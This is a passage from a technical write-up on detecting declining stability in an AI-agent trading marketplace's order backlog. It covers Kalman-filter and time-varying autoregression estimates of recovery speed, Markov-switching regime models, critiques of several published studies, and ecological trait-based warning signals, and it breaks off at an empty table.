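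### Combining the evidence

Since the shape of the rise is rarely enough, the operator should combine several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Only the mean or the noise shifts | Phi changes in one step | Stability erodes gradually | The update passes the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Starts at the update | Starts at the update | Often starts before the update | Backlog starts to grow at the update |
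| Shape in a rolling window | Mean: a hump in phi, one window long. Noise: a ramp in the variance only | A ramp one window long, then flat | A rise that outlasts the window and often steepens | No rise beforehand |
| Variance and phi | Mean: both rise until the operator subtracts each version's mean. Noise: only the variance rises | Both rise, then level off | Both keep rising | Neither settles while the backlog grows |
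| After a rollback | The old level or noise returns | Phi returns to its old value | Phi keeps rising | The backlog may or may not recover |
| Best-fitting model | A step in the mean or the noise | A step in phi | A straight line or a power law | Exponential growth from the update on |

If phi clearly began to rise before the first agent switched, the update cannot have started the rise. A rise that begins after the switch is weaker evidence that the update caused it, because in a marketplace with frequent updates, nearly any rise will closely follow one. An update may also raise phi in one step while a growing load continues to raise it, in which case a model with both a step and a slope should fit best.

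A rollback is the most informative test, because a steady decline can't produce a rise followed by a fall. The operator can run the old model, the new one and the old one again for equal periods, then compare phi in the middle period with the average of the other two. Detecting a difference of 0.1 this way takes about 380 readings per period, or 48 days in total, instead of six months.

But a backlog that stays high after a rollback doesn't rule out the update as the cause. Jäger and Füllsack note that it may be difficult or impossible for a system to return after a critical transition. The provider may also have retired the old model, in which case the operator can't roll back and has only the evidence from before and after the switch.

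## Estimating stability with parameters that vary over time

A rolling window treats phi as fixed for 22 days at a time, even if the population changes every few days. Time-varying autoregressions instead let phi, the usual backlog and the size of the hourly shocks change from one reading to the next. Psychologists use them too, and *Changing Dynamics* (2017) argues that treating a person's dynamics as fixed is unrealistic when the aim is to bring about change, such as fewer symptoms.

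The simplest version lets only phi move. With x(t) again the distance from the usual backlog, the model is

x(t+1) = phi(t) · x(t) + noise

phi(t+1) = phi(t) + step

Phi follows a random walk whose steps have mean zero and standard deviation q. This is a state-space model, in which one equation describes how a hidden quantity (here phi) changes and another links it to the readings.

### One cycle of the Kalman filter

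The Kalman filter is an algorithm that estimates the hidden quantity and updates both the estimate and its standard error with each reading. Suppose the hourly shocks have a standard deviation of 50 orders, q is 0.0026, and the current estimate of phi is 0.70 with a standard error of 0.043. The backlog is 100 orders above its usual level. One cycle then goes as follows.

1. Predict phi. The estimate stays at 0.70, because the next step is as likely to go up as down. The variance of the estimate grows by q², from 0.001849 to 0.001856.
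2. Predict the backlog. It should be 0.70 · 100 = 70 orders above normal. The variance of this prediction is 50² for the shock plus 100² · 0.001856 for the uncertainty about phi, or 2,519 in total.
3. Compare. The backlog turns out to be 90 orders above normal, so the prediction error is 20.
4. Correct phi. The gain, which converts an error in orders into a change in phi, is 100 · 0.001856/2,519 = 0.0000737. Multiplying by 20 gives 0.0015, so the new estimate is 0.7015.
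5. Correct the variance. Multiplying it by 1 − 100 · 0.0000737 gives 0.001842, for a standard error just under 0.043.

The correction is small because an extra 20 orders could easily be an ordinary shock. In a quiet hour, with the backlog only 10 orders above normal, the same error would move the estimate of phi even less, by 0.00015, so the estimate changes mostly during surges.

### The step size is a window in disguise

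After enough cycles, the growth in variance in step 1 balances the reduction in step 5. From then on, the weight of each reading fades exponentially with age, at a speed that depends on q. A rolling window of

n = 2 · sqrt(1 − phi²)/q

readings has the same random error and the same average age of data. At phi = 0.7 this is 1.43/q, so the filter above corresponds to a window of about 550 hours. An operator who switches from windows to a filter still has to choose a window, but now does so by choosing q.

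| Step size q | Equivalent window | Random error in phi | Time to register half of a jump from 0.7 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 4,760 hours | 0.010 | 1,250 hours |
| 0.0026 | 550 hours | 0.030 | 145 hours |
| 0.02 | 71 hours | 0.085 | 20 hours |

With q at 0.02, the estimate would be above 0.8 about 12% of the time even if phi stayed at 0.7. With q at 0.0003, the estimate would lag behind real changes, which is harder to notice. If phi rose steadily from 0.7 to 0.8 over 42 days, the estimate would reach only about 0.72, with a standard error of about 0.015 that is correct only if phi moves as slowly as the operator assumed.

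The operator can estimate q from the data by maximum likelihood. Steps 2 and 3 give the probability of each reading under a given q, and the estimate is the q that makes the whole record most probable. But one window contains little information about q. At q = 0.0026, phi typically moves by 0.06 in 540 hours, only twice the standard error of a single estimate of phi from that window.

The limit on accuracy under steady drift also remains, since such a filter lags as much as its equivalent window. Giving phi a slope as well as a level can remove the lag, but fitting a straight line doubles the standard error at the latest hour. If phi rose in a straight line by 0.0001 an hour for 1,000 hours, fitting the line would reduce the error from 0.056 to about 0.045. At the rate from the log-probability study, about ten endpoints would change models in that time, so the line would have to stay straight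 through all of those changes.

The model also has to let the size of the shocks vary over time. Suppose the hourly shocks double to 100 orders and the operator leaves the setting at 50. The filter then gives each surge too much weight in estimating phi, and its equivalent window shrinks from 550 hours to 275. It would report a standard error of 0.03, when random error alone is 0.043.

### Letting parameters move more freely at a deployment

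When the deployment log shows a large update, the operator can add extra variance to phi in step 1 for that hour only. If such updates might typically change phi by 0.1 in either direction, the extra variance is 0.1², or 0.01. The standard error then rises from 0.043 to 0.109, and the same 20-order error moves the estimate of phi by 0.009 instead of 0.0015.

If the update raised phi to 0.8, the filter would register about 60% of the rise within two days, compared with 22% without the extra variance. The standard error would still be about 0.07, so the operator couldn't yet be sure of the change. If the update left phi unchanged, the estimate would typically stray by about 0.05 in those two days.

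The extra variance should scale with the order volume involved, so an update to a single average endpoint needs almost none. The usual backlog and the shock size each need their own extra variance. An alternative is to enter the update as an explanatory variable and estimate the size of its effect. The University of Liverpool's *State-space models with change points for regime shift detection* does this for step changes and changes of trend in ecological records.

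When updates are missing from the log, one option is the newer Bayesian models described in *Time-Varying Multi-Seasonal AR Models* (2024), which allow quiet periods, gradual changes and abrupt jumps without requiring their dates. The paper also notes that analysts rarely force the coefficients to stay in the stable range. An estimate of phi slightly above 1 can therefore be a chance result.

### Tests of time-varying models

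Ives and Dakos (2012) developed these methods to detect regime shifts in *Detecting dynamical changes in nonlinear time series using locally linear state‐space models*. Their models include measurement error, so errors in counting need not distort phi, and there are versions for one series or several. The University of Washington's *Time-Varying Vector Autogressive State-Space (TVVARSS) models* describes an R package that fits a Bayesian version.

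Dakos and colleagues applied the single-series model to their simulated resource. They compared a version in which only the mean varied with one in which phi varied too, and the second fitted far better (P < 0.0001). Because a variance can't be negative, the usual test is too conservative, and the correct p-value for a single varying coefficient is half the standard one. The estimated phi rose towards the collapse, with a Kendall's tau of 0.74. A model with three lags gave a tau of only 0.16 and sometimes indicated instability too early, which suggests keeping the model simple.

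The estimated step size was 0.015, equivalent to a window of roughly 100 readings at phi = 0.7, ignoring measurement error. The same study's rolling window was about five times as long.

If the mean and phi can both change at every reading, no record contains enough data to estimate them, so they have to be constrained to vary smoothly. Laitinen, Dakos and Lahti (2021), in *Probabilistic early warning signals*, used a Bayesian prior that favours smooth curves, with a length scale that plays the role of q. They tested the method on 250 simulated records that ended in a collapse and 250 that did not, with an average of 93 readings before each collapse. A non-Bayesian model with the same moving parameters detected slightly more collapses but raised considerably more false alarms.

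Results on their three real records depended heavily on the choice of method. Before a collapse of the gut bacterium *Akkermansia* in one person, phi rose strongly when estimated with the rolling window or the Bayesian model (p < 0.001), but showed no rise with the non-Bayesian model (p = 0.90). The collapse coincided with food poisoning, an outside shock, so the rise may have been unrelated to the collapse. All three records ended in a shift, so they provide no evidence about false alarms.

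Laitinen and Lahti (2022), in *Probabilistic Multivariate Early Warning Signals*, extended the model to several series that share one phi that varies over time. They simulated communities of plants and pollinators, usually ten species, and worsened conditions until a species died out. The shared model detected 71% of the approaching collapses on average, compared with 51% for the next best method, which averaged the species' autocorrelations in a rolling window. With only 50 time points, the shared model detected about half, while the other methods did little better than their 10% false-alarm rate.

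This is the most promising result here for a marketplace with a separate queue for each endpoint, but it comes from a single ecological model. The method also assumes that shocks to different series are independent. If 100 endpoints provide only as much information as about ten independent series, as in the earlier example of correlated shocks, the model's standard error would be about a third of the true one. Because all series share one phi, instability in only a few of them is hard to detect. When conditions worsened for only one or two species, the model with a shared phi had no clear advantage.

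### Shocks that last several hours

All these models assume uncorrelated shocks. If traders' surges last several hours, the shocks have a lag-1 autocorrelation of their own, rho. Boettner and Boers give the value that the ordinary estimate of phi then approaches:

r = (phi + rho)/(1 + phi · rho)

With phi at 0.7, raising rho from 0 to 0.23 increases the estimate from 0.70 to 0.80. The surges last longer, although no agent clears orders more slowly.

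Their correction uses the prediction errors left over after fitting r:

1. Compute the lag-1 autocorrelation of the prediction errors, s. In a long record it approaches phi · rho · r.
2. Add r and s to get a, which equals phi + rho.
3. Divide s by r to get b, which equals phi · rho.
4. Solve for phi = (a + sqrt(a² − 4b))/2. (The published formula omits the square on a.)

In the example, r is 0.801 and s is 0.129, so a is 0.93, b is 0.161 and phi comes out at 0.70.

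Boettner and Boers tested the correction on 500 simulated systems whose stability never changed while rho rose from 0 to 0.6. Variance and lag-1 autocorrelation gave false alarms in nearly every run, while the corrected estimate gave no more than expected by chance. When the noise was uncorrelated, the corrected estimate missed slightly more real transitions than the usual indicators did.

The simulated records had at least 10,000 readings, or 14 months of hourly backlogs. The correction multiplies the standard error of phi by (1 − phi · rho)/(phi − rho), which is 1.8 in the example. Detecting a rise in phi from 0.7 to 0.8 would therefore take about 1,460 readings (61 days) per window instead of 540.

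The formulas are also symmetric in phi and rho, so a marketplace that recovers slowly from short surges (phi 0.7, rho 0.23) produces the same autocorrelation pattern as one that recovers quickly from long surges (phi 0.23, rho 0.7). Step 4 assumes that phi is larger, which the operator could check by measuring how long surges of incoming orders last.

### Long memory and a separate noise level

A population whose recovery speeds vary widely can have long memory, which a single phi describes badly. *Bayesian identification of early warning signals for long-range dependent climatic time series* (Sørbye, Myrvoll-Nilsen and Rue, 2026) replaces phi with the Hurst exponent H, which is 0.5 for independent readings and approaches 1 as memory lengthens. Its model blends two long-memory processes with different exponents, shifting steadily from one to the other over the record. The model gives the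 probability that H has risen, and the paper counts a probability above 95% as a warning.

In simulations with random starting and ending exponents, the model detected 29% of increases with 200 readings, 53% with 500 and 67% with 1,000. Rolling windows detected 18%, 31% and 43%. H was falling in practically all of the other records, and fewer than 1% of them gave a false warning. The false-alarm rate should be closer to 5% for a system that isn't changing.

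Sørbye and colleagues' most useful result for the marketplace comes from reanalysing 17 periods before abrupt warmings in Greenland during the last ice age. Two earlier Bayesian models had assumed that variance and autocorrelation rise together as recovery slows, and both found significant increases in autocorrelation in the same five periods. When they modified one of these models to let the variance change separately, none of the five increases remained significant, though the variance had probably risen in each case. A new trading model that places orders in larger bursts could also add noise that raises the variance, and an operator whose model ties variance to autocorrelation could wrongly infer that recovery is slowing.

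### The claim that eigenvector rotation comes first

With two measured quantities, such as backlog and price, phi becomes a two-by-two matrix that describes how a deviation in either one affects both an hour later. Its eigenvectors are the combinations of deviations that shrink while keeping the same proportions, and each eigenvalue is the fraction of its combination left after an hour. The largest eigenvalue is used in place of the single number phi.

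*Eigenvector rotation precedes eigenvalue-based early-warning signals* (Ngueuleweu Tiwang, 2026) claims that the eigenvectors rotate well before the eigenvalues change. It argues that eigenvectors respond in proportion to a small change in conditions, while eigenvalues respond only in proportion to the square of that change. The paper uses a Kalman filter to track beta, the percentage change in humidity for each 1% change in temperature, in 284 months of satellite data from three regions. It reports that beta leads lag-1 autocorrelation by 14 to 24 months.

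The premise is wrong in general, because eigenvalues usually change in direct proportion to changes in the parameters too. This follows from the formula for the eigenvalues of a two-by-two matrix, which *Early warnings of critical transitions through vector autoregression* (Hobden, Ritchie and Ashwin, 2026) uses to calculate standard errors. If backlog and price don't affect each other, raising the backlog's phi by 0.01 raises its eigenvalue by exactly 0.01. Near a fold, the recovery rate follows a square-root law, so it changes even faster as the tipping point approaches.

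Beta also doesn't appear to measure what it is meant to measure. The model sets log humidity equal to beta times log temperature with no constant term, so beta mostly reflects the level of humidity. Tropical air with 16.5 grams of water vapour per kilogram at 300 kelvin gives log 16.5/log 300 = 0.49, the same as the paper's tropical average. With humidity in kilograms per kilogram, the same air gives −0.72. The physical law that the paper cites to support a value near 0.5 gives about 18.

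The validation also has problems. After running the filter, Ngueuleweu Tiwang smoothed beta backwards, so each month's value depends on later data. The autocorrelation is calculated over a trailing 24-month window, so it lags by about a year. Beta would therefore appear to lead by about a year even if both changed at the same time. Five of the 18 best-fitting lags are exactly 24 months, the longest in the results, which can happen when two series are unrelated and the search runs to its limit. Ngueuleweu Tiwang acknowledges that the leads still need a permutation test. None of the three regions tipped during the record.

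The six simulations don't support the claim either. Beta missed the fold, the standard tipping point, while autocorrelation gave an alarm 169 steps ahead. In a model of the Atlantic circulation that tipped at step 200, beta's lead was 200 steps, so the alarm came at step 0, before the filter could estimate anything from the data. Every simulation included a change, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

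Tracking several quantities together can still be useful. Hobden and colleagues estimate the eigenvalues directly and can distinguish a system approaching a fold from one about to begin growing oscillations.

### A moving mean or a slower recovery

When the backlog stays high for a day, either the agents are clearing a surge slowly, which implies a high phi, or the usual backlog has risen. If a model lets both phi and the mean backlog vary over time, how much of the change it attributes to each depends, in a short record, mostly on the step sizes the operator chose. Letting the mean move quickly lowers the estimate of phi, as an overly flexible detrending filter does, and holding the mean nearly fixed raises it.

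Suppose phi stays at 0.7 but the mean backlog wanders by about 5 orders an hour, a tenth of the size of the hourly shocks. Fitting a model with a fixed mean to 540 hours of data would give an estimate of 0.8 for phi. The autocorrelation at a lag of ten hours would help distinguish the wandering mean from a true phi of 0.8, because it would be about 0.33 in the first case and 0.11 in the second, with a standard error of about 0.09. In a 100-hour record, if the mean wandered enough to produce the same estimate, the difference between the two autocorrelations would be smaller than the standard error.

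Dakos and colleagues could separate a change in the mean from a change in phi because their record was long and phi rose almost to 1. The marketplace operator is looking for a smaller change in a shorter record, so it helps to fit the model three times, letting only the mean vary, only phi vary, and both vary, and to report all three results. If they disagree, the record of incoming orders may show which is right, because if heavier demand raised the usual backlog, orders received should show a matching rise.

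## Allowing for several recurring regimes instead of one baseline

A model with a drifting phi suits a population that changes gradually, but some populations move back and forth between a few conditions. If a provider has an outage, for example, many of the marketplace's agents may call a fallback model for a day and then return to their usual one. The backlog then has two kinds of normal behaviour, and a single baseline doesn't describe either of them.

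### Hidden regimes and switching probabilities

A regime is a distinct mode of behaviour. In *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, Hamilton (1989) let the parameters of an autoregression depend on a regime that nobody observes directly. Using data on American national output after the Second World War, Hamilton found that growth switched repeatedly between a positive and a negative rate, and that a typical recession permanently lowered output by 3%.

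For the marketplace, a Markov-switching autoregression can take the form

B(t+1) − mu_s = phi_s · (B(t) − mu_s) + noise with standard deviation sigma_s

where s is the regime in hour t+1. Each regime has its own usual backlog, phi and shock size. The chance of each regime in the next hour depends only on the current regime. The numbers below are invented.

| | Normal regime | Fallback regime |
|---|---|---|
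| Usual backlog | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| phi | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Standard deviation of shocks | 50 | 80 |
| Chance of normal next hour | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Chance of fallback next hour | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Average duration | 100 hours | 20 hours |

If a regime continues each hour with probability p, it lasts 1/(1 − p) hours on average, so a staying probability of 0.99 gives an average of 100 hours. Durations vary a lot. Half of the normal periods end within 69 hours, and 37% last more than 100. The marketplace spends five sixths of its time in the normal regime.

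As with a one-off jump in the usual backlog, ignoring the regimes raises the estimate of phi. Suppose both regimes have a phi of 0.7 and shocks with a standard deviation of 50, and differ only in their usual backlog, which is 1,000 in one and 1,200 in the other. The usual backlog then has a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.99 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.94. After each switch, the actual backlog closes 30% of the gap to its new usual level every hour. A single phi fitted to a long record comes out at 0.84 rather than 0.7.

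### One step of the regime filter

The regime filter works like the Kalman filter, except that it updates the probability of each regime instead of an estimate of phi. Suppose the backlog is 1,100 orders and the operator is 90% sure that the marketplace is in the normal regime. An hour later, the backlog is 1,190.

1. Predict the regime. The probability of normal is 0.90 · 0.99 + 0.10 · 0.05 = 0.896, which leaves 0.104 for fallback.
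2. Predict the backlog under each regime. Normal gives 1,000 + 0.7 · 100 = 1,070, and fallback gives 1,200 − 0.9 · 100 = 1,110.
3. Compute how likely the new reading is under each regime. The prediction errors are 120 orders, or 2.4 standard deviations, under normal and 80 orders, or one standard deviation, under fallback. The normal curve gives densities of 0.00045 and 0.00303.
4. Multiply each density by the probability from step 1 and divide by the sum of the two products. Normal falls to 56% and fallback rises to 44%.

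The sum in step 4 is also the overall probability density of the new reading. Adding up its logarithm over the whole record gives the log-likelihood, which the operator maximises to estimate all the parameters. Hamilton (2016), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, warns that the likelihood can have several local peaks, so the search should be run from many starting points.

Analysts often publish smoothed probabilities, which also use readings from after the hour in question. These are better for dividing a past record into regimes, but a smoothed probability that rises before a collapse doesn't count as a warning, because nobody could have computed it at the time.

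### Stability of the whole mixture

Suppose agents on the fallback model resubmit unfilled orders, so that phi is 1.1 in the fallback regime and 0.7 in the normal one. If the fallback regime is in force 20% of the time, deviations still shrink in the long run, because the average logarithm of phi is 0.8 · log 0.7 + 0.2 · log 1.1 = −0.27, equivalent to shrinking by 23% an hour. The variance may still be infinite, depending on how long the unstable periods last.

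If chance picks the regime afresh every hour, the squared deviation is multiplied on average by

0.8 · 0.49 + 0.2 · 1.21 = 0.63

This is below 1, so the variance is finite. Now suppose the fallback regime continues each hour with probability 0.99, while still taking up 20% of the time overall. Each further hour multiplies the squared deviation by 1.21, while the chance that the period lasts that long falls by only 1%. Since 0.99 · 1.21 = 1.20 is above 1, longer periods contribute more to the average even though they are rarer, and the variance is infinite.

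*Spectral Characterisation of Covariance Existence in Markov-Switching Affine Recurrences* (Tai, 2026) proves an exact test for finite variance in systems whose deviations shrink in the long run. For each pair of regimes, the operator multiplies the probability of moving from the first to the second by the square of the second regime's phi, then puts the products in a matrix. If every regime has some noise, the variance is finite exactly when the largest eigenvalue of this matrix is below 1. The table applies the test to the marketplace, again with 20% of the time in the fallback regime.

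| Average length of an unstable period | Variance, in units of sigma² | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 hours (drawn afresh each hour) | 2.7 | 0.78 |
| 2 hours | 3.2 | 0.81 |
| 3 hours | 4.2 | 0.85 |
| 4 hours | 6.6 | 0.90 |
| 5 hours | 17.9 | 0.95 |
| 6 hours or more | Infinite | Undefined |

The limit is about 5.5 hours. Each regime's phi and share of time stay constant throughout the table. An operator who tracked only phi within each regime would miss the whole decline, so operators also need to monitor how long regimes last.

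A real backlog can't have infinite variance, because the number of agents and orders is limited, but its measured variance would depend mostly on the longest unstable period so far and would jump whenever a longer one occurred. Tai simulated two systems with the same shocks and the same sequence of regimes, differing only slightly in how fast deviations grew in the unstable regime. The sample variances settled in the system that passed the test but kept changing sharply in the other, even in long records.

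Durations are hard to estimate because each period counts as only one observation. If the operator has seen five unstable periods averaging four hours, the true average could be anywhere from about 2 to 12 hours, so it could be below or above the limit.

Capping the length of unstable periods helps keep the variance finite. The 5.5-hour limit assumes that an unstable period is equally likely to end in any hour, however long it has already lasted, so a few last very long. If every unstable period had the same length and normal periods still ended at random, the variance would stay finite for lengths of up to 24 hours. An automatic rollback after six hours would therefore be a safeguard, even if it hardly changed the average duration. *Explicit-Duration Markov Switching Models* describes models that allow any distribution of durations, including one with a cap.

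With two or more measured quantities, switching can destabilise a system that is stable in every regime. *Vector AutoRegressive Moving Average Models*, a review, cites a proof that stability within each regime is neither necessary nor sufficient for stability overall. For example, suppose that in one regime the backlog's deviation is twice the price's deviation an hour earlier, and the price returns to normal. In the other regime, the backlog and price swap roles. Either regime alone eliminates any disturbance within two hours. If the regimes alternate every hour, a price deviation of 1 becomes a backlog deviation of 2, then a price deviation of 4, and so on.

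### Regimes that return and versions that don't

The method suits an agent population when the same conditions recur, such as when agents switch to a fallback model or roll back to an earlier version. Daily load cycles can also qualify, but the switching probabilities should then depend on the hour, because the switches happen at set times of day.

Recurrence helps mainly because the operator can pool all visits to a regime. If the operator estimates phi from a single fallback period of 20 hours, the short-window bias described earlier makes a phi of 0.9 look like about 0.72. If 20 such periods share one phi and one usual backlog, pooling them reduces the bias to about 0.01. Where records show which model handled each request, the operator should use them to label the regimes, and keep the filter for conditions that the logs don't show, such as a provider reducing the model's reasoning when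 its servers are busy.

Sometimes the backlog triggers the switch. *Consistency of the maximum likelihood estimate for Non-homogeneous Markov-switching models* (2013) discusses a similar case in ecology, the yearly counts of lynx trapped in north-west Canada from 1821 to 1934. In one model of these data, the population tends to fall if the count two years earlier was above about 1,400. If agents turn to the fallback model when the backlog is high, the unstable regime begins when there is already a large deviation to amplify. Tai's test doesn't cover this case because it assumes the regimes switch independently of past shocks.

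The method fails when each new version puts the marketplace in a state it has never been in before. The filter's probabilities always add up to 1, so it has to assign every hour to the regimes it knows. If the known regimes have phi values of 0.7 and 0.9 and a new model gives 0.8, the filter will report an uncertain mixture of the two. Its predictions will be nearly as good as those of the correct model, so the mistake will barely show in the prediction errors. A new model with a phi of 1.05 is more dangerous, because the filter may at first classify it as the familiar fallback regime.

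When a recurring-regime model is fitted to data that changed only once, it can estimate that the latest regime will never end. Monge, Hurtado and Infante (2025), in *Time trends and persistence of the return difference between growth and value*, analysed the gap between an index of cheap "value" shares and one of fast-growing "growth" shares over 4,095 days. Their two-regime model put the first 2,896 days in one regime, with an average gap of 445 points, and the remaining 1,199 days, from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in March 2020, in the other, with an average of −1,020. The estimated probability of staying in the same regime from one day to the next was 0.99966 for the first regime and 1.0000 for the second, which implies that the first lasts about 2,950 days on average and the second lasts forever.

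The first duration is based on one completed period and the second on none, so neither is a useful estimate of how long such regimes last. Monge and colleagues also conclude that the gap began to correct itself after the switch, but only the mean differs between the two regimes in their model. Their separate estimates of persistence before and after March 2020 were both compatible with shocks that never fade. A series with such shocks can drift for years, so a two-mean model may split it into long high and low stretches even if there are no regimes.

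Hamilton's survey describes a model by Siddhartha Chib that suits populations that keep moving to new versions. In this model, the system never returns to an earlier regime, and each switch gives it a new set of parameters, which may be close to the old ones. The model treats these one-off breaks as a special case of Markov switching. A later extension uses the size and timing of past breaks to predict future ones. For instance, if earlier updates typically changed phi by 0.02, the operator can expect the next version's phi to be near the current one.

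Other models allow both returns to known regimes and switches to new ones. *Asymptotic properties for weak Markov-switching AR(p) models* (2026) suggests extending its method to a possibly infinite number of regimes. In a common version of such models, each switch leads either to a known regime, with a probability that grows with the number of past visits to it, or to a new one. This would let the operator recognise a rollback without assigning every new version to an old regime. But a new regime starts with no data, so estimating its phi takes as long as for any new version segment.

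### Choosing the number of regimes

Adding a regime always improves the fit, so the operator needs a rule for when to stop. The usual likelihood-ratio test compares the improvement with a standard chi-squared distribution, which is wrong here because the switching probabilities have no true values to estimate if there is only one regime. Hamilton notes that the BIC score relies on the same assumptions as this test.

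He describes an alternative score by Aaron Smith, Prasad Naik and Chih-Ling Tsai that penalises rarely visited regimes heavily. With N regimes and k regression coefficients in each, it is

−2 · log-likelihood + sum of T_i · (T_i + N · k)/(T_i − N · k − 2)

where T_i is the estimated number of hours in regime i. The operator chooses the number of regimes with the lowest score. Suppose a two-regime model of a 540-hour record has 400 hours in one regime and 140 in the other, with two coefficients per regime. Splitting the 140 hours into two regimes of 70 is worthwhile if it raises the log-likelihood by at least 13. Splitting them into 130 and 10 requires an increase of 39.

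The ordinary scores can favour regimes with no practical use. In hourly electricity data from 2019 to 2025, *State-dependent marginal emission factors with autoregressive components* (2026) found that three regimes scored better than two, but rejected the third, which covered less than 1% of the hours and seemed to represent outliers. *Asymptotic properties for weak Markov-switching AR(p) models* gives an example of a fitted regime that the system leaves at the next step with probability 0.9997. Such a regime lasts about one reading on average, which suggests the model has too many regimes.

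A regime can also fit a few readings so closely that its estimated variance shrinks towards zero, which makes the likelihood extremely large. *Classifying Brazilian Monetary Policy States with Interest Rate Gaps and Markov Models* (2026) rejected two models for this reason, although their BIC scores of −7,762 and −7,924 were far lower than the selected model's 167 (lower is better). In the marketplace, a frozen data feed that repeats the same backlog for several hours could cause this. Setting a minimum variance for each regime prevents it.

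Regimes that differ only in phi are especially hard to find. *Detecting long-lived autodependency changes in a multivariate system via change point detection* (Cabrieto, Adolf and colleagues, 2018) simulated records in which only phi changed. With 100 readings in each phase, even a change of 0.2 was extremely difficult to detect. With 50, the switching model had an 80% chance of detection only when phi changed by 0.6. AIC, which penalizes complexity less than BIC does, chose three regimes instead of two in up to half of the records in some settings.

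Cabrieto and colleagues also analysed 1,474 mood reports from a patient over 239 days while he or she reduced a dose of antidepressants. AIC and BIC both favoured four regimes, but they kept two, partly because of the simulation results. Phi for the five moods ranged from −0.06 to 0.12 in one regime and from 0.65 to 0.93 in the other. The patient relapsed around day 127, but the brief switches into the high-phi regime became frequent only after day 153, too late to warn of the relapse. A change-point method applied to the same data found a lasting rise in autocorrelation at day 86. This is weak evidence that either method would work as an alarm, because it comes from one patient and the methods disagree.

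Even a real regime may be too rare to estimate well. Postwar US data contain about 50 quarters of recession, which Hamilton considers enough to estimate one or two parameters. He advises letting only the most important ones switch, such as the intercept and the variance. The marketplace operator also needs phi to switch, which takes more data. Detecting a rise in the fallback regime's phi from 0.9 to 0.95 takes about 710 readings before the change and as many after it. Since that regime is active one sixth of the time, each set of readings would take about six months to collect.

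A short record may also contain too few of a regime's extreme hours. Ang and Bekaert (2002), in *Regime Switches in Interest Rates*, doubt that anyone could reliably estimate how fast high American interest rates return to normal without data from 1979 to 1982. They also found that they could identify the regimes more clearly by adding related series, such as the gap between long-term and short-term rates, to the short-term rate. The marketplace operator could add each endpoint's response time and error rate, which may reveal a switch to a fallback model before the backlog does.

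## Monitoring agents that adapt while stability declines

The methods so far look for changes in the backlog. As conditions worsen, the agents may change how they trade, for example by checking orders less carefully or resubmitting them sooner. The deployment log doesn't record when these changes happen. They may be visible before the backlog changes, but they can also keep the backlog looking normal while the marketplace loses its ability to recover.

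### Traits that shift before a population collapses

Biologists have tested whether individuals change measurably before their population collapses. In *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, Clements and Ozgul (2016) set up 60 populations of the predatory microbe *Didinium nasutum*. In three of four groups, they cut the prey supply from 300 a day to none over 10, 15 or 20 days. Every day, they counted the predators in a sample of each population and measured their width.

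They computed five indicators from the counts, including lag-1 autocorrelation and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). They also used the mean and standard deviation of body size, and tested all 127 possible combinations of the seven indicators.

1. Each day, take every indicator's current value, subtract its average so far and divide by its standard deviation so far.
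2. Reverse the sign of indicators that should fall before a collapse, such as mean body size.
3. Add up the results.
4. Count a warning if the sum exceeds its own running average by two standard deviations.

The best combination used the coefficient of variation and both measures of size. The leading combinations detected up to 65% of collapses and gave false alarms in about 10% of the well-fed populations.

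Clements and Ozgul also report that 85% of the highest-scoring combinations included body size, or about 60% with a threshold of one standard deviation. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 96 of the 127 combinations (76%) include body size. The analysis also covered only 16 collapsing populations and ten stable ones, so the best of the 127 combinations probably scored well partly by luck.

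A later experiment gives better evidence about timing. In *Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high‐throughput ecological experiment*, Cerini, Jackson and colleagues (2025) filmed populations of another microbe, *Paramecium caudatum*, every three hours while adding more copper each day. Average swimming speed fell below that of unpolluted populations 2.1 generations (about two days) before the collapse. Body length followed at 1.3 generations, and the coefficient of variation of abundance at 1.13. Speed then levelled off before numbers fell, so someone watching only speed might have concluded that the microbes had adapted.

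The sequence did not appear when the researchers added flatworms that eat *Paramecium*. The *Paramecium* population began to fall immediately, with no clear change in speed or length. Copper is also known to interfere with how these microbes feed, so the copper itself, rather than any loss of stability, may have changed their speed.

Field evidence is harder to interpret. According to *Science at Risk* (2025), whale body sizes and catch records contained warning signals up to 40 years before whale stocks collapsed worldwide. But if whalers took the largest animals first, average size would also have fallen through a composition effect, because fewer large whales remained.

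### Tipping points that move

A population's tipping point can move if its members adapt. The ecologist Vasilis Dakos and others argued in 2019 that research on tipping points should account for evolution. *Fast environmental change and eco-evolutionary feedbacks can drive regime shifts in ecosystems* (Chaparro-Pedraza, 2021) models a population that reproduces less well at low density. The population collapsed once environmental stress exceeded 1.95 if it could not evolve, but if it could, it was able to survive stress of up to 2.2, provided that the stress rose slowly enough.

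The speed matters because evolution takes time. When stress rose to 2.0 over 100 days, the population adapted and survived. When it rose to the same level over 50 days, stress exceeded what the population's current traits could withstand, and the population collapsed. Populations with more varied traits evolved faster and could survive faster increases. Two other models, of a predator with its prey and of a shallow lake, showed the same pattern. Chaparro-Pedraza notes that nobody has documented this kind of collapse in a natural ecosystem.

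Adaptation can also weaken the warning. Suppose stress rises from 1.0 to 1.2 while adaptation moves the tipping point from 1.95 to 2.15. The distance between them is still 0.95, so phi does not change if it depends on that distance. Phi starts to rise only when adaptation falls behind, by which time the population may have used up most of its capacity to adapt.

Evolution can also make an ecosystem collapse sooner. Monash Lens' *How do ecosystems collapse?* describes an experiment in which researchers let a community of microbes evolve for 4,000 generations. Communities that evolved in mild conditions became more sensitive to stress and collapsed sooner, while species in communities that evolved under stress could coexist in much harsher conditions. The loss of tolerance appeared only when the researchers applied stress. They could measure it because they had frozen samples of the original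 community and could expose the original and evolved communities to the same stress.

An operator who already replays recorded surges to test new models could also use them to test how adaptation has changed the agents, by saving copies of the agents' prompts and memories and comparing how old and new copies respond. If agents have spent months in a quiet market, the replay may show that they handle surges worse than they used to, even though phi is still 0.7.

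### How control hides a decline

Operators react to indicators too. Suppose the marketplace keeps a reserve of fast agents that can clear up to 20% of any excess backlog per hour. The ordinary agents initially clear 30%, which gives the usual phi of 0.7. As the load grows, the share they clear falls by 0.002 · t² after t weeks. A controller brings in just enough of the reserve to hold phi at 0.7.

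| Week | Cleared per hour by ordinary agents | Cleared per hour by the reserve | Phi | Phi if the reserve failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
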